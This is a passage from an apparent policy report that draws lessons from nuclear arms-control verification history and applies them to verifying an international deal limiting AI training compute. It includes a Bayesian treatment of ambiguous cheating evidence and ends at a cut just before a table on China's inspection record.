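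Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains why the consultants doubted that inspection alone would work. Peaceful and military atomic work are much the same for most of the way from mine to bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage. A single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium that bombs need, would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good people would want such a dreary job. They also expected an agency that only did inspections to fall behind the science, because its inspectors couldn't look for processes they didn't know about.

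So they proposed to change what inspectors would have to find. According to the summary that Atomic Archive reproduces, an international Atomic Development Authority would control all uranium mining, run every plant that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under license. Since nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found one wouldn't need to determine its owner's intent. Control of the mines would also keep uranium from hidden plants. But national governments would have to give up a whole industry.

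Acheson and James Conant, another committee member, described even this plan mainly as a "warning device" that would show when a country had started work on a bomb, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress.

### Who gives up what first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to negotiate. Baruch presented his version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the international authority and added penalties. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any punishment, and he wanted no veto to protect a country that broke its promise. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

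Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a draft treaty, which the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) summarized in a cable home that evening. The treaty's members would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee would study how to police production and punish violators. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

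The two plans put nearly the same steps in opposite orders:

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| Then | Transfer dangerous plants to the authority in stages | Destroy all bombs within three months |
| Last | Stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones | Work out inspection and sanctions |
| Who is exposed meanwhile | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while the US keeps its bombs | The US, which gives up its bombs before anyone can look for a Soviet project |

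Each government had good reason to refuse the other's proposed sequence. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and saw the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Under Gromyko's plan it would have given up the bomb with almost no chance of catching a secret Soviet project in time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had already launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945.

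The Soviet Union objected to revealing its secrets before the United States had committed itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote Wallace and call the arrangement a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then withdraw with little to lose. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had presented much the same point as an advantage. In their chapter on the transition, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, they assured American readers that the plants would stay in the US throughout, so a breakdown at any stage would leave the country in a favorable position.

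The consultants hadn't wanted to write about stages because, according to Wu, they feared that a schedule would build distrust of other countries into the plan. Members of Acheson's committee insisted on including them. One was General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and wanted to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them. The stages didn't solve the problem, because they left the American bombs, which Moscow most wanted gone, until last.

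The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records the February 1947 speech in which Gromyko made his best case for banning atomic weapons before setting up controls. He argued that a full control system would take a long time to design and that a ban should not wait for it. Countries had already outlawed poison gas, he said, and atomic weapons were worse. But the gas agreement he had in mind covered use in war, which the victim notices at once. His treaty would also have banned making and keeping bombs, which a government could do in secret.

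### Would better inspection have saved the plan?

In the autumn of 1946, the UN commission's scientists reported that nothing in the available scientific facts made effective control technically unworkable. They had set aside the question of political feasibility, and the Soviet member called their conclusion hypothetical because the Americans had supplied most of the information and withheld some.

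At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The Soviet position on inspection shifted. Documents from Stalin's files show that in November 1946 he approved a call for special inspection bodies, weeks after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In the later talks, Soviet diplomats accepted periodic visits to declared plants but not resident inspectors. Wu quotes the commission's complaint that they "virtually ignored" hidden plants.

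A better inspection plan probably would not have changed the result. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Baruch's team wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise. Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, although Acheson and Wallace both thought it hardly mattered. They reasoned that other countries could respond to a serious violation whatever the Security Council did, if necessary by going to war.

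Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. One cause was the trade-off between transparency and security. They find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union, because a list of atomic sites could also be used to choose targets. The United States had its own reason for secrecy, since it owned fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and an honest count would have shown Moscow how weak the American deterrent was.

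### Open Skies

By 1955 the American and Soviet governments had both publicly admitted that inspectors had no sure way to find bombs that a country had already built and hidden. Complete nuclear disarmament was therefore impossible to verify, and the two governments began to consider smaller measures.

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange full plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, was meant to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed. It wouldn't have limited any weapons. The Soviet Union had suggested something similar in May, with inspectors on the ground at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

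Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower that his Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial photography was plain espionage. He had a point, because Soviet diplomats could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and maps, while American planners didn't know where many Soviet targets were. The photographs would also have exposed Soviet weakness. Many American officials feared in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and aerial pictures eventually showed that it wasn't.

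The United States took the pictures anyway, using U-2 spy planes that began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 at a height Soviet fighters couldn't reach. This gave Washington much of what it had asked for, but gave Moscow nothing in return and no say over what the planes photographed.

### What the Geneva experts thought a network could detect

A test ban looked easier to check than a ban on bombs, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. Their report of August 21 proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with a staff of about 30, and about ten ships. Aircraft would collect air samples to look for radioactive debris.

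Underground tests were the hardest to identify because rock traps the debris, leaving mainly the shaking as evidence. Analysts can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the first ground movement that seismographs record. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station first records a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a pull. This method works only when the signal is strong enough for the first movement to show clearly above the background noise.

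The experts expected their network to correctly identify about 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, which is about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that seismic signals alone could not distinguish from a test of that size. Inspectors could visit the sites of these events. But the experts had little data on underground tests to base this estimate on, because only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957, had produced useful seismic records.

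The United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada in October 1958 and presented the results to the Soviet delegation in Geneva in January 1959. The first movement of the ground had been harder to read at long distances than the experts assumed. Explosions also shook the ground less than expected, so a test of a given size resembled a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. American scientists now thought the network would work as promised only for explosions of at least about 20 kilotons, instead of 5.

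Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the agreed report and suspected that Washington was looking for a way out. Within a few months, an American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner found that better instruments and more unmanned stations could restore much of the lost detection capability. The detection limit therefore depended on how much equipment the two sides were willing to install, and where.

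### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300, so a 300-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton one. Normally an underground explosion crushes the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock only flexes and springs back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves.

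The difficulty is digging the hole. According to a later rule of thumb for deep salt, full muffling takes a cavity with a radius of roughly

$$r \approx 25\ \text{m} \times W^{1/3}$$

where $W$ is the yield in kilotons. The volume therefore grows in direct proportion to the yield. A 5-kiloton test would need a cavity 86 meters across, with a volume of about 330,000 cubic meters. A 300-kiloton test would need about 20 million cubic meters, more than seven times the volume of the Great Pyramid. The tester would also have to get rid of the salt unnoticed, keep the roof from falling in and stop radioactive gas from leaking out.

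The United States confirmed the effect in 1966, when it set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and measured a reduction by a factor of about 70. But in 1959 nobody had tested it with a nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favored a test ban, had to present the theory to Soviet scientists that November. He later wrote that he had been embarrassed, because doing so implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on an enormous scale.

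In February 1960 Eisenhower tried to get around the uncertainty by proposing a narrower ban, which would leave out underground tests that registered below magnitude 4.75. American scientists equated that threshold with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted this on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests voluntarily while their scientists improved the instruments. The leaders planned to discuss the remaining issues at a summit in Paris. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. The incident led to the collapse of the summit and damaged the best chance so far of agreeing on inspections.

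### Three inspections or seven

The remaining dispute was over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. Visiting all of them would have meant sending foreign teams across the Soviet Union many times a year. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed annual quota set by political agreement.

The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. It lowered its demand to between eight and ten by the end of 1962 and to seven in February 1963, partly because American research had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than previously estimated. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961 and offered two or three in December 1962. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat a few would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned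 eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had talked his ministers into accepting three and then looked foolish when the Americans asked for more.

The gap of four had some practical meaning. Suppose that seismographs record 30 ambiguous events in the Soviet Union in a year, that secret tests are among them, and that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognize a test site when they reach one. (The number 30 is illustrative.)

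| Secret tests in the year | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% |

Neither three nor seven inspections would reliably catch a single test. Seven would be much more likely than three to catch a country that ran a series of five, which it might need to develop a new weapon. With a penalty of 5 for being caught, as in the earlier examples, three inspections would deter a series with a gain of up to about 3.8, and seven would deter one with a gain of up to about 16. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious events first, which raises the odds of detection under both quotas, but they might also reach the right area and find nothing, which lowers them.

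A table like this can show how much each extra visit adds to verification, but not how much verification a government should want. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, where opponents already thought seven visits were too few, while Khrushchev regarded each visit as a chance to spy. The two sides also hadn't settled how the inspections would work, so agreeing on five visits wouldn't have completed the treaty.

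### A ban that needed no inspectors

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow, set aside a ban on underground testing, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. It provides for no inspectors or control posts.

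A country could watch for most of these violations from outside the testing country. Wind carries debris from an atmospheric test across borders, and in 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb within days of the test. Sound from an underwater explosion can cross an ocean. The clause on underground tests bans only those that spread debris abroad, where other countries could detect it.

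The exception was space, where the United States had no satellites built to detect nuclear tests until October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. The governments had accepted this gap because the instruments were already being developed and a secret test in deep space would be expensive and difficult.

### Did technology set the limits, or did governments?

The simplest reading is that detection technology determined the treaty's scope. The treaty covers only tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The American inspection quota also fell as the seismic evidence improved, which is consistent with negotiators paying attention to the science.

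The timing of the 1963 treaty is harder to explain by verification. Eisenhower had offered to ban only atmospheric tests in April 1959. Kennedy and Macmillan offered the same ban without international inspection in September 1961, and in August 1962 they proposed a treaty very close to the final one. Moscow rejected all three offers. Detection instruments changed little between August 1962 and July 1963, when the treaty was agreed. The larger changes were political, as the United States and the Soviet Union had finished large series of atmospheric tests, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the Soviet Union was quarreling openly with China. Public anger about fallout had also been growing for years, and a ban on atmospheric tests addressed it even if underground testing continued.

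The second reading, that governments chose how much risk to accept, comes from Nancy Gallagher's history, which Daley draws on. People who dislike a treaty can then exploit real uncertainty to argue against it. Daley's example is the cavity dispute. Opponents of a ban assumed suitable geology, easy digging and no leaks, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the physics.

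The later record supports Gallagher. Seismology improved greatly over the next three decades, but this moved the dispute to smaller explosions without ending it. Countries signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, with opponents again arguing that small or muffled tests could escape detection.

Technology still matters on her reading. If seismographs in 1963 could have distinguished every test from every earthquake at a distance, there would have been no inspection quota to argue over, and opponents would have needed a different objection. The two readings are compatible if technology determined which bans could work without inspectors, and politics determined whether governments wanted any of those bans and how much risk they would take to get a wider one.

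Daley expects the same contest over a limit on AI training runs. Opponents could present every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that the whole deal is unverifiable, and some of their objections would expose real defects. To distinguish those objections from the rest, he suggests that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent teams repeat them and publish the margins of error. A panel that both sides trust could handle results too sensitive to release. These steps wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but they would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection each time the parties neared a deal.

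### What happens to the part a deal leaves out

Negotiators in these years found several ways to fit a ban to what they could observe. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have made any national plant for bomb material illegal, so inspectors would only have needed to find one. Eisenhower's 1960 proposal set its threshold at the smallest explosion that seismographs could identify. The 1963 treaty, the only one of the three to come into force, left almost all underground testing out of its ban.

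The 1963 treaty sharply reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Testing moved almost entirely underground, where the treaty still allowed it. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than half of their nuclear tests after 1963 and went on developing new warheads.

A deal on AI training could have a similar gap. As Daley points out, developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run, by giving it more computing time to reason when it answers a question. If a deal covered only training, developers would have a reason to shift more of their effort to this method.

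The superpowers could accept a test ban in 1963 that still allowed underground testing partly because they gained less and less from each new warhead design. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which the value of better AI would level off, so whatever an AI deal left out could matter much more than underground testing did.

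## Ambiguous evidence of cheating and how treaties collapse

Analysts rarely catch a government in the act of cheating. More often, they notice something odd, the other government offers an innocent explanation, and the two sides argue for years over whether it is true. The analysts should be less worried the more often they would see the same thing if nobody were cheating.

### What an alarm is worth

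Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of rivals cheat, and that a check flags 80% of the cheaters but also 10% of the rivals that comply. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 would cheat, and the check would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 40 of the 135 flagged rivals, or about 30%, would be cheating.

It is easier to add further evidence if we work with odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of an alarm if cheating}}{\text{chance of an alarm if complying}}$$

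Suppose the odds that a state is cheating start at 1 to 19, or 5%, and that an alarm has an 80% chance of going off if the state is cheating and a 10% chance if it isn't. Because an alarm is 8 times as likely if the state is cheating, one alarm raises the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30%. A second, independent alarm raises them to 64 to 19, or about 77%.

Now give the same alarms to a trusting analyst, who starts with a 1% suspicion, and a hostile one, who starts at 50%.

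| Suspicion at the start | After no alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 1% | 30% | 77% | 96% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

After the same alarm, an analyst who already trusted the rival can still think it is almost certainly complying, while one who distrusted it is nearly sure it is cheating, without either making a mistake. Further alarms bring their views closer together only if they agree on how reliable the check is and the alarms are independent. If a laboratory is contaminated, for example, a second positive test from it might add no evidence to the first.

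The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that people with different views of Soviet motives would demand different levels of verification for a nuclear testing treaty, so nobody could call such a treaty verifiable or unverifiable on technical grounds alone.

Six disputes show how this works out in practice.

| Dispute | What the accuser saw | How long it ran | How it ended |
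|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A huge radar far from the border | 1983–1989 | Soviet admission, then dismantling |
| "Yellow rain" | Yellow spots, refugee accounts, toxin tests | Since 1981 | The US never withdrew the charge |
| Soviet test yields | Seismic signals that seemed too strong | Most of the 1980s | New checks and ratification in 1990 |
| North Korean enrichment | Intelligence about a secret uranium program | 2002–2003 | The 1994 deal collapsed |
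| Russia's 9M729 missile | Flight tests from two kinds of launcher | 2013–2019 | The INF Treaty ended |
| New START | Refused inspections, then missing data | 2022–2026 | Suspension, then expiry |

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might instead guide interceptors toward incoming warheads. Satellites could show where a radar stood, but they couldn't settle whether it was for early warning or for guiding interceptors. According to American instructions for a later treaty review, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, comparing visible features would give "only ambiguous conclusions".

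In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the late discovery to cloud and long Arctic nights. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites, but the Reagan administration said it could run missile defenses for much of Soviet Asia.

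Soviet officials also made countercharges about American radars in Greenland and England. In September 1987 they let three members of Congress and their advisers spend four hours at the site. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs, found cheap construction with no protection against a nuclear blast, and concluded that the unfinished radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The State Department was not persuaded. Its complaint was about the radar's location, and the visitors had mainly learned about its quality and likely use.

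Soviet officials had already conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly called it an "open violation" in an October 1989 speech, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, explains the motive in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts. The radar was for early warning, and a legal site in the far north would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure, so the military chose a cheaper site and used a cover story.

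The United States was right that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but the most frightening explanation, that the radar was preparation for a nationwide missile defense, was wrong. The location rule helped because it let the US establish a violation without proving what the radar was for.

### Yellow rain and Soviet test yields

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described attacks with a yellow, rain-like substance and handed in leaves with yellow spots. An American laboratory reported finding toxins in some samples.

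In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) argue that the yellow spots taken as evidence of toxin attacks were honeybee droppings. Scientists in several countries examined at least 100 samples of the spots under the microscope, and every one consisted mainly of pollen. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two colleagues saw wild bees, flying too high to be easily visible, cover about an acre with identical spots. Villagers in China had mistaken a similar shower for poison in 1976. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no toxins.

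The original laboratory also produced many false alarms. An internal Army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people in the comparison group, or about 16%. The laboratory had found toxins in nearly 40% of samples from alleged victims. Even if every alleged victim had been poisoned, a positive result would multiply the odds of poisoning by only about 2.4, raising a 5% probability to 11%.

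The interviews had the same weakness, because interpreters had picked out refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. When a US government team began checking the stories properly in late 1983, some witnesses changed their accounts. One man who had claimed to have seen an attack "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about it.

Meselson was a leading critic of the charge at the time, so his account isn't neutral. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, is less certain. He reports that several of the original analysts stood by their conclusion, that toxins may have broken down before later tests, and that some evidence remained secret. But he agrees that the investigation was badly flawed. As of 2021 the US had not withdrawn the accusation, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). The real Soviet biological weapons program went largely undetected while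 American officials pursued what was probably a false alarm.

Geology caused the mistake in the dispute over test yields. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from its seismic magnitude $M$:

$$M = A + B \log q + \text{bias correction}$$

Here $q$ is the yield in kilotons, and $A$ and $B$ come from past tests of known size. The American values came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan doesn't, so an explosion of the same size sends out a stronger signal there. Analysts who corrected too little for the difference would mistake legal tests for violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska in 1965 that looked like 300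 kilotons by the Nevada formula. An error that large would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 560.

The Reagan administration called Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests "likely". Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charge to a failure to correct properly for geology. With the best correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce, given that the largest Soviet tests were close to it.

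The treaty's remedy was for each side to give the other the true yields of two tests at each distinct testing area, which would have let analysts calibrate the formula. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify partly because they doubted the yield estimates. The exchange took place in 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect.

### Three agreements that ended

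In 1992, international inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its declaration, and North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites. The dispute led to the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors present, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 1998, American intelligence suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri was a secret nuclear plant. US inspectors went there in May 1999 and found empty tunnels, which settled the matter.

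In October 2002 American officials said that North Korean diplomats had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The US and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and within about two months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. In 2007 US intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that large-scale enrichment work had continued, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans an enrichment plant that appeared to work. The suspicion was broadly right, though nobody had known how advanced the program was. Stopping the oil had also ended the checks on plutonium, which had been working.

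The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The US raised a suspect missile, the 9M729, with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. American intelligence later said Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers, so the violation became clear only when analysts combined the evidence from both kinds of test. Russia said the missile's range was just under 500 km. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. When Russia displayed the missile's container in January 2019, American officials stayed away because looking at it wouldn't show how far the missile could fly. The US withdrew from the treaty that August.

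New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the limits. The US later reported that it could no longer confirm this and said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026.

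### Did doubt kill these treaties?

One way to judge is to ask whether an agreement would have survived if both governments had known all the facts.

New START probably wouldn't have lasted any longer. The pandemic stopped its inspections, but Russia refused to let them resume because relations had collapsed. The later doubts about Russian warhead numbers were mostly a result of that collapse. Similarly, the main US allies accepted the evidence that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, but Russia still kept the missile. Krepon suspects, and says he is speculating, that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987. The US had another reason to leave, because China was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to the US.

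Uncertainty about North Korea's enrichment program did more damage to the Agreed Framework. If American officials had known the program was years from producing a bomb, they would have had a stronger case for keeping the plutonium freeze while they negotiated. But many in the Bush administration already disliked the deal, and the promised reactors were far behind schedule, so the agreement might have failed anyway.

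Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about test yields as an excuse not to ratify the treaty, because they wanted to keep testing new warheads and ratification would have led to pressure for a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a ban, but the neglected geology and the delayed data exchange both fit the argument.

The ABM Treaty survived the proven violation at Krasnoyarsk. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty prohibited, not over concerns about Russian compliance. In this small group of treaties, clear evidence sometimes led the parties to repair the agreement, and unclear evidence never destroyed one that both sides still wanted. The group leaves out deals that governments never signed because they expected such disputes, and doubt may matter more in those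 cases.

### Ambiguous signs in AI

Inspectors might find fewer AI chips in a country than sales records show it bought. The gap can be large, as in the earlier example of the cloud company Megaspeed, where about 50,000 Nvidia chips were unaccounted for. The owner may have put the chips in storage, resold them or kept poor records. Smugglers may have taken them without the government's knowledge. A gap is therefore stronger evidence that chips are missing than that the government has violated an agreement. It is stronger evidence of a violation if the country's records are usually accurate.

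A visit could settle doubts about an unexplained data center, as one did at Kumchang-ri, but it would have to happen much faster. The Kumchang-ri visit took months to arrange, while an operator can stop a forbidden training run and start serving customers within minutes, so a late visit might find only permitted work.

The hardest sign to interpret is a model that seems too good for its declared compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that appears to have used three times its declared compute might come from a developer whose methods are a year ahead. The developer may also have trained it on the answers of a rival's model, which takes much less compute than learning the same things from scratch. If 80% of cheaters and 30% of honest developers would produce such a model, seeing one would raise the probability of cheating from 5% to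 only 12%.

American analysts could also repeat the Nevada mistake by judging Chinese training runs with formulas based on American ones. A deal could reduce this risk by having each side verify the compute used to train a few of the other's finished models, much as the 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of known yields. The exchange would have to start as soon as the deal did, without waiting for skeptics to be satisfied.

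False alarms could also be a problem for the automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. If software checked 1,000 sites once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would trigger 120 needless inspections a year. Staying within the 20 a year that MIRI's draft treaty allows would require a false alarm rate below 0.17%.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, then a researcher at RAND, argued in *After Detection* (1961) that detecting a violation is not enough, because the response a government expects is what deters it from cheating. A democracy may hesitate to respond because doing so is expensive and means admitting that the agreement has failed, and unclear evidence gives it another reason to wait.

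How sure should a government be before it acts? If a response would prevent the harm $M$ from a real violation, but would cost $F$ if the rival turned out to be innocent, it is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above

$$p = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The table uses illustrative costs for three responses, with a violation that would do harm of 40 or 400.

| Response | Cost if the rival is innocent | Certainty needed, harm of 40 | Certainty needed, harm of 400 |
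|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an inspection | 2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| End the deal | 60 | 60% | 13% |
| Sabotage the suspected site | 400 | 91% | 50% |

With a harm of 40, a government that starts with a 5% suspicion should ask for an inspection after one alarm and leave after two. With a harm of 400, one alarm is enough to make leaving better than doing nothing. If each side of a deal had a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm each year, there would be an 88% chance of at least one within ten years. A deal is therefore fragile, even if nobody cheats, when the parties believe a secret AI lead would be decisive and have nothing to try before leaving.

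Tucker recommends a similar sliding scale. He would accept a "preponderance of evidence" for raising a concern or asking for an inspection, but wants evidence close to the criminal standard of proof before other countries impose sanctions. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told him that strict standards would mean "no penalty for future violations". Both positions make sense if the early responses do little harm and are easy to reverse.

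Consultative commissions are the least demanding way to handle ambiguous evidence of cheating. The ABM Treaty and SALT I had one, where American and Soviet officials discussed complaints in private. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that most early American complaints concerned gray areas, which the two sides settled by writing clearer rules. A commission doesn't have to decide who was guilty. The Carter administration said the activities it had questioned had either stopped or turned out to be harmless. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, thought Carter's team had accepted violations.

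Privacy can make it easier for a cheater to back down. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the Krasnoyarsk radar had become a matter of "face". But public pressure also worked there, since the US refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down. Time is the bigger problem for AI. The disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 each took about six years, while the leader in Gan's main example had 12 months to discover a secret advance and respond. An AI commission would need deadlines, and automatic inspections if the answers were unsatisfactory.

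Challenge inspections provide better evidence about a suspicion, so they suit the 30% case well. They work best when the treaty defines what counts as a violation. Visitors spent four hours inside the buildings at Krasnoyarsk but changed few minds, because they and the State Department were answering different questions. An AI deal could partly avoid this problem by banning undeclared clusters above a certain size, regardless of their use.

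Graduated penalties let a government respond before it is certain that the other side has cheated. In 2023 the US answered Russia's suspension of New START by withholding some of its own data, and said it would reverse this if Russia returned to compliance. The penalty was proportionate, but it didn't bring Russia back. The fuel cutoff to North Korea also looked like a limited step, yet North Korea treated it as the end of the deal. An AI deal could list the penalties in advance and specify what the accused must do to have them lifted, so that neither side mistakes a penalty for withdrawal from the deal.

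Trade measures are easy to adjust by degrees. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. They propose the threat as a way to reach a deal, but economic pressure could also help enforce it. The US might tighten chip export controls slightly after an unexplained gap and relax them after a successful inspection. This works only if the US has eased its controls as part of the deal, because it can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds. China could also retaliate. In September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026), so a dispute over AI compliance could easily get mixed up with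 one over tariffs.

**Sabotage** requires more certainty than any other response, but a government may attempt it with less. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes possible attacks on a rival's AI project, from covert interference to strikes on data centers. A government can act on secret evidence without convincing anyone else, which avoids delay but also removes a check on its mistakes. In August 1998 the US fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because a single soil sample had tested positive for an ingredient of nerve gas. Tucker points out that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result and nobody had tested comparison samples. A mistaken strike on a Chinese data center could start a war. Even the threat of covert sabotage would create new false alarms, because engineers would have to wonder whether an ordinary fire or software failure was an attack.

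## China's record on intrusive inspection

Many checks in a US-Chinese restraint deal would depend on China letting foreign inspectors into its data centers. China has let international inspectors into chemical factories and civilian nuclear plants for decades. But it has never accepted inspection of its nuclear weapons or signed a treaty that limits how many it may have.

| Regime | What China accepted | What it refused or held back |
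|---|---|---|
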